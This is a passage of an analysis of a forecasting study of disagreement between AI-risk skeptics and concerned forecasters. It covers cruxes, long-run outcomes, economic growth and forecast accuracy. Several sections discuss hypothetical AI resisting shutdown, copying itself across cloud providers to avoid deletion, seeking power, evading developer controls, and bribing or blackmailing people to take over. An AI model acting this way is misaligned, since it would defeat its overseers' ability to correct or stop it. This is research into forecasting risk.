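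The most divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of AI risk. Riley, who was concerned, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if they did, or raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, which FRI's method combines into about 5%. Most of the weight therefore falls on the outcome in which Riley becomes more worried, and expected disagreement rises by 10.33%. Using Riley's 20% instead, expected disagreement would hardly change.

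The main difference between the Riley and Claire example and the Blake and Yael example is whether the event would worry or reassure the concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues describe divergent cruxes as cases where the groups interpret the same information differently, but that is nearly as true of Blake and Yael as of Riley and Claire, since Blake's forecast barely moves whatever METR finds. Skeptics thought most of the events on the list were less likely than the concerned group did. For such an event, FRI's method predicts that it probably won't happen, and that the concerned participant will then move towards the skeptic if the event would have been bad news, or the two will move further apart if it would have been good news. This explains why evidence of dangerous abilities and sudden gains in efficiency rank as convergent, while a six-month pause in AI research and a solution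 to alignment rank as divergent.

### How reliable the rankings are

Each group had only 11 people, so one or two unusual answers could change a question's rank. Only five concerned participants answered some of the quick questions. To test how much the rankings depended on chance, FRI repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from its participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions by value of information each time.

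The concerned group's question about alignment researchers stayed near the top of the ranking. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples. Much of the lower ranking was noise, particularly for the skeptics, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many questions were not reliably better than others.

Some participants gave probabilities that contradicted their own other answers. FRI asked them to revise these, then discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts, six because they were still impossible and seven because they implied certainty about the catastrophe if the event did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this 2% consistent with a few honest mistakes. But four of the discarded sets concerned the skeptics' top question, which left answers from only seven skeptics on that question.

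FRI also never asked participants how likely catastrophe would be if an event did not happen, although much of the METR result depends on those forecasts. Its software for calculating the two measures, *voivod*, has a separate function for studies that collect them, so a repeat of the study could ask for them directly.

The concerned participants' median answer to the question about escalating disasters reversed when they spent longer on it. In the ten-minute version, the median participant's forecast would rise to 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version, it would fall to 17%, turning one of the group's biggest red flags into a green flag. Individual answers to the one-hour version ranged from 6% to 90%. Eight concerned participants answered the first version and seven the second, so a change in who answered may explain part of the reversal. Rosenberg and colleagues take the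 reversal as a reason to doubt how robust any of the conditional forecasts are, and say there is little evidence on whether people can make such forecasts well.

Participants could also read the same question differently. Most seem to have considered what an event would indicate about the world in 2030, rather than what it would cause. Someone might be more worried after the US adopted strict AI laws, for example, because only alarming developments would have persuaded Congress to pass them. Alex Lawsen pointed out that when asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines something that only technically meets the definition. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that this could make people appear to disagree even if they would react the same way to the same event, and that better wording would only partly help.

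The METR question is also open to interpretation. FRI required models to "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment, but left the evaluators to decide what counted as effective resistance. One reader asked online whether a model would pass by renting space from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that someone deleted, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The second would be much harder for a large model that needs specialized hardware. Two skeptics, Blake and Eve, suspected that safety organizations might be too ready to announce a positive result. Blake would have given a far lower forecast for a model doing these things unprompted in the real world.

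FRI asked about each event separately, so nobody said what they would believe if several happened together. We can't simply add up the effects, because if METR finds these abilities, AI is also more likely to be writing and deploying better AI. A run of surprises could bring the groups much closer than any single answer would, or drive them further apart. The study is therefore good evidence that none of its questions would settle much alone, but weaker evidence that the groups will disagree as much after everything people learn by 2030.

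## Long-run expectations, standards of evidence and the record so far

Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "powerful AI" and would have a panel of US economists judge whether it had arrived.

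FRI's third hypothesis was that the groups had different expectations for the longer term. At a participant's suggestion, FRI surveyed everyone about the next 1,000 years. It counted six outcomes as bad, three of which were forms of extinction: people using AI to cause it, AI causing it intentionally, and AI causing it by accident. The fourth was the loss of half the world's population. In the other two, well-being in the median country fell below 4 out of 10, either because people misused AI or because AI caused the decline without human direction. The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

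These are the median chances of at least one bad outcome:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No bad outcome in 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row gives totals of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. Medians don't have to add up to the total, and the skeptics' three periods come to almost 40%, so the gap between the groups may have been even smaller. The groups differed mainly on timing. The concerned group thought humanity would probably be safe if it got through this century, while the skeptics expected most of the danger to come later.

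However, the groups seem to have had different disasters in mind. For outcomes before 2100, the skeptics' medians add up to 0.06% for the three forms of extinction and 6.5% for very low well-being, while the concerned group's add up to 15.5% and 3%. The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state (4% against 2%). FRI did not ask which outcomes people expected after 2100, so the skeptics' later risk could be mostly extinction or mostly misery. Some of the agreement therefore comes from combining very different outcomes in one question.

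The concerned group also thought the best outcome was more likely. Its median forecast was a 38% chance that the world would deploy powerful AI by 2100 and well-being would exceed 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% among the skeptics. The skeptics thought it more likely that AI would leave life roughly as good as it is now, or that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely.

### When AI would take over from humans

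FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a displacement would necessarily be bad.

The skeptics' date is surprising, since they expected powerful AI by 2100. FRI held follow-up calls with three of them and found several reasons for the delay. AI that could do 95% of cognitive tasks might still need people for the rest, as self-driving cars have often needed human help with unusual situations. Physical skills, which an AI would need to control resources, might take much longer to develop than cognitive ones. Useful training data might run out, and two skeptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn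 from sensory data as humans do. People might also decide not to deploy powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Quentin, a member of the concerned group, doubted that AI would need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it and do a lot through computers alone. Others in the group expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and soon far surpass humans. The early agreement about powerful AI is therefore fairly limited, since a skeptic could accept that AI would outthink people at most paid work and still expect people to own the factories, run the governments and decide where to use it.

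### Explosive economic growth

The dispute over how quickly AI would change the world was clearest on economic growth. FRI asked whether world output in any year by 2070 would be more than 15% above its previous annual record. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest probability any skeptic gave was 11.2%, below the concerned group's lowest of 15%.

Xander, who was concerned, argued that a growing population used to produce more ideas, which led to more resources and then more people. This loop weakened when population growth stopped following economic growth. Xander thought AI could restart it, and that companies could build data centers to house more digital workers much faster than humans could raise another generation. Kim, a skeptic, answered that books and computer chips had also helped people make more books and chips, without causing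 explosive growth. Kim added that companies like Google could already afford to hire many more people to research AI but chose not to. Xander thought good researchers were too scarce, and that cheap AIs able to do the research would solve this. Dean, another skeptic, pointed out that even if AI could do the research, new data centers and chip factories would take years to build.

People also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Across both groups, ten participants would become more worried, eight less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Two members of the concerned group, Vincent and Stella, gave almost opposite answers:

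| | Chance of 15% growth | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% |

Vincent thought economically useful AI and AI that could destroy the world would have a lot in common, so very fast growth would be a warning. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella reasoned that if growth reached 15%, people must have learned to control very powerful systems. A later catastrophe would then require those methods to fail on even more advanced systems. Vincent started at about 30% and Stella at about 10%. They would be 59 percentage points apart if the growth happened, but Stella would be the more worried of the two if it didn't. Part of this disagreement comes from the question's wording, since Vincent might also be reassured by proof that humans were in control.

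### Steps to extinction and steps to survival

FRI's fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different views of the world that went beyond AI. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, as the skeptics thought, or that humans would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves, as the concerned group thought.

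Skeptics often argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. Most of the written debate was about four of them:

1. **AI becomes powerful enough in time.** Skeptics thought this would need fundamental breakthroughs, followed by slow adoption. Some concerned participants thought developers could get there by combining and extending existing methods.
2. **It has goals that lead it to kill everyone.** Skeptics thought that few possible goals would benefit from this, and that AI trained on human data would probably learn human values. Stella answered that a system might imitate human behavior in training without working like a human mind inside, then behave very differently in a new situation.
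3. **It succeeds.** Skeptics pointed out that people are spread across the planet. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian town reachable only by air or sea. Concerned participants replied that an advanced AI could first make the world less dispersed, or invent weapons that nobody had thought of.
4. **People fail to stop it.** James, a skeptic, compared humanity to an immune system that would react to early harm. Riley, who was concerned, thought the responses to nuclear weapons and climate change had been poor, and that regulation usually came years after the first problems.

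If all four steps are necessary, a skeptic can multiply their probabilities and get a small number. Teshi, from the concerned group, noticed that the group did the same calculation for human survival. For humans to survive, researchers might have to solve alignment, competing companies might have to use the solution, and governments might have to control anyone who refused. Multiplying those probabilities gives a small chance of survival.

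Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can't show which side is right. Four steps that each have a 50% chance, given the ones before, have about a 6% chance of all happening. That would make either extinction or survival unlikely, depending on which outcome required the four steps. The answer also depends on how the steps affect each other. An AI far more capable than humans would find it easier both to kill people and to avoid being stopped, so treating those steps as independent could understate the risk. Kim saw an opposite effect, in which a more powerful AI would have less reason to fear humans and get rid of them.

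Wesley, who was concerned, pressed Blake on this during a video call. Blake thought the future was too complicated for anyone to predict extinction within one human lifetime, and compared doing so to hitting a tiny bullseye in geological time. But Blake also said that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how this led to a risk of one in a thousand, or why humans would be fine in 99% of the outcomes nobody had foreseen if the future was so unpredictable.

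Wesley's question exposes a gap in Blake's argument. Complexity makes any particular story less likely, whether it ends in disaster or survival. To conclude that the risk is very low, Blake also needs to assume that societies usually find some way to cope. History gives that assumption some support, but it might not hold against an opponent more intelligent than humans.

### Which history to use

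The skeptics drew mostly on the history of technology, in which new inventions take a long time to spread, people keep using old ones, and predictions of upheaval often turn out to be wrong. They concluded that AI was unlikely to be invented, be adopted and then cause extinction in the 77 years to 2100. James said he would think very differently about the risk in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

The concerned group pointed out that humans drove many large mammals extinct and that other human species disappeared after ours emerged. They argued that we should expect something similar if AI became as superior to us as we were to those species. Blake objected that nobody had tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and Claire noted that people mostly leave ants alone. The concerned group replied that AI could wipe us out without hating us. It might destroy what we need to live while using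 the planet for something else, much as people have often wiped out animals without meaning to.

Pascal, from the concerned group, took a more promising approach by asking whether the skeptics would change their forecasts if they were convinced that an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes, and Claire thought people might well get rid of ants if it took so small a share of their resources. Pascal would be less worried if killing everyone would always be difficult for any AI. So the resources an AI would need to kill everyone mattered to both sides, though they disagreed about how great those would be.

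The concerned group often complained that base rates (how often similar things have happened before) were a poor guide to something as new as AI. But the comparison with other species is also a base rate, and one member lowered their forecast after learning that our record with other human species was less bleak than they had thought. Much of the disagreement was about which past events resembled advanced AI.

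The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments that nobody could test. Eve cited Andrei Plakhov, an AI specialist at the Russian company Yandex, who argued that engineers give real systems limited goals. An AI running a paper clip factory, for example, would have a deadline and a budget, and would gain little from making more than a certain number of clips. It might steal or injure people to meet its target, but it would have no reason to take over the world.

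Wesley replied by citing a mathematical paper whose results on power-seeking also covered systems with limited goals. He thought the same ordinary reasoning that might lead a weak system to steal could lead a very powerful one to take control from humans. Eve answered that the paper did not show how this would end in extinction. Dean doubted that its results applied to general AI with more complex goals, trained on human data.

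### How strong the evidence for a worldview difference is

Rosenberg and colleagues based their conclusion about worldviews on these discussions and on whose opinions people trusted. Each group expected to learn more if its own side's experts changed their minds than if the other side's did. The researchers argue that if the disagreement were only about facts, learning new facts should have changed people's minds. They also acknowledge that they did not study worldviews in detail and that participants got little new evidence about the future of AI from talking to each other.

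The discussions show that people used different standards of evidence when they talked about AI, but they are weaker evidence that the difference extends to other subjects. A skeptic who thinks alignment researchers are wrong about AI has reason to ignore their forecasts, even if both groups would reason identically about volcanoes or pandemics. FRI could test this by giving the same people theoretical arguments about unrelated subjects and seeing whether the groups still split. The authors suggest similar research. In the 2022 tournament, experts were more worried than superforecasters about every source of extinction, which fits a general difference in outlook, but people who worry about a danger may also be more likely to become experts in it.

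This hypothesis is also hard to separate from the one about long-term expectations. Someone who thinks AI won't overtake humans until 2450 will give a low risk estimate for 2100, whatever they think of theoretical arguments. But they may have chosen 2450 because they trust the slow pace of past change more than theories about AI improving itself.

### Whose forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's first 38 resolved questions in 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

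| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. This counts against the skeptics' tendency to expect slow change, at least in AI's abilities on tests. It is weaker evidence about whether they were right to doubt that AI would spread quickly through the economy or want to harm people.

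Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts made the larger errors. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide removed directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

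Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, where such formulas do well. This result is weak support for the skeptics' reliance on base rates, because the formulas miss breaks from the past, and the rapid arrival of dangerous AI would be one.

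FRI found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk to humanity. These results cover the whole tournament, not the 22 people in the later project.

One of the project's 2030 questions asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The answer is already clearly yes. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Millennium Prize list and Hilbert's, in November 2026. The skeptics' median forecast was 20% and the concerned group's was 10%, so the skeptics did slightly better on this question.

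Neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended much on whether AI solved such a problem. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't. By FRI's count, seven of the eight concerned participants who answered would become more worried if AI solved the problem. Their group's median could still be lower in that case because the middle forecasts for the two cases may come from different people. Three of the nine skeptics who answered would also become more worried, and the other six would not change their forecasts.

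Scoring only the questions that resolve early would be a mistake, because it tends to favor whoever gave the higher probabilities. An event can settle a question as soon as it happens, but forecasters who expected nothing to happen usually have to wait until the deadline to be proved right.

The answers to two of the questions on which the groups differed most will depend on the wording. The METR question requires evaluators to find all three abilities, so evidence that AI can replicate would not be enough if people could still shut it down. The other is whether developers will try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%. Hacking, seizing computing power and evading the developers' controls would all count as seeking power, but FRI did not specify how long a shutdown must last.

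Two other questions cannot be answered before 2030. The first is whether an AI will beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions that year, half of which have long records of past data. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. The second, which was the most informative question for the skeptics, depends on what the tournament's superforecasters say about extinction from AI when FRI asks them again in 2030. Meanwhile, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has started a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who make new forecasts about AI roughly every month.
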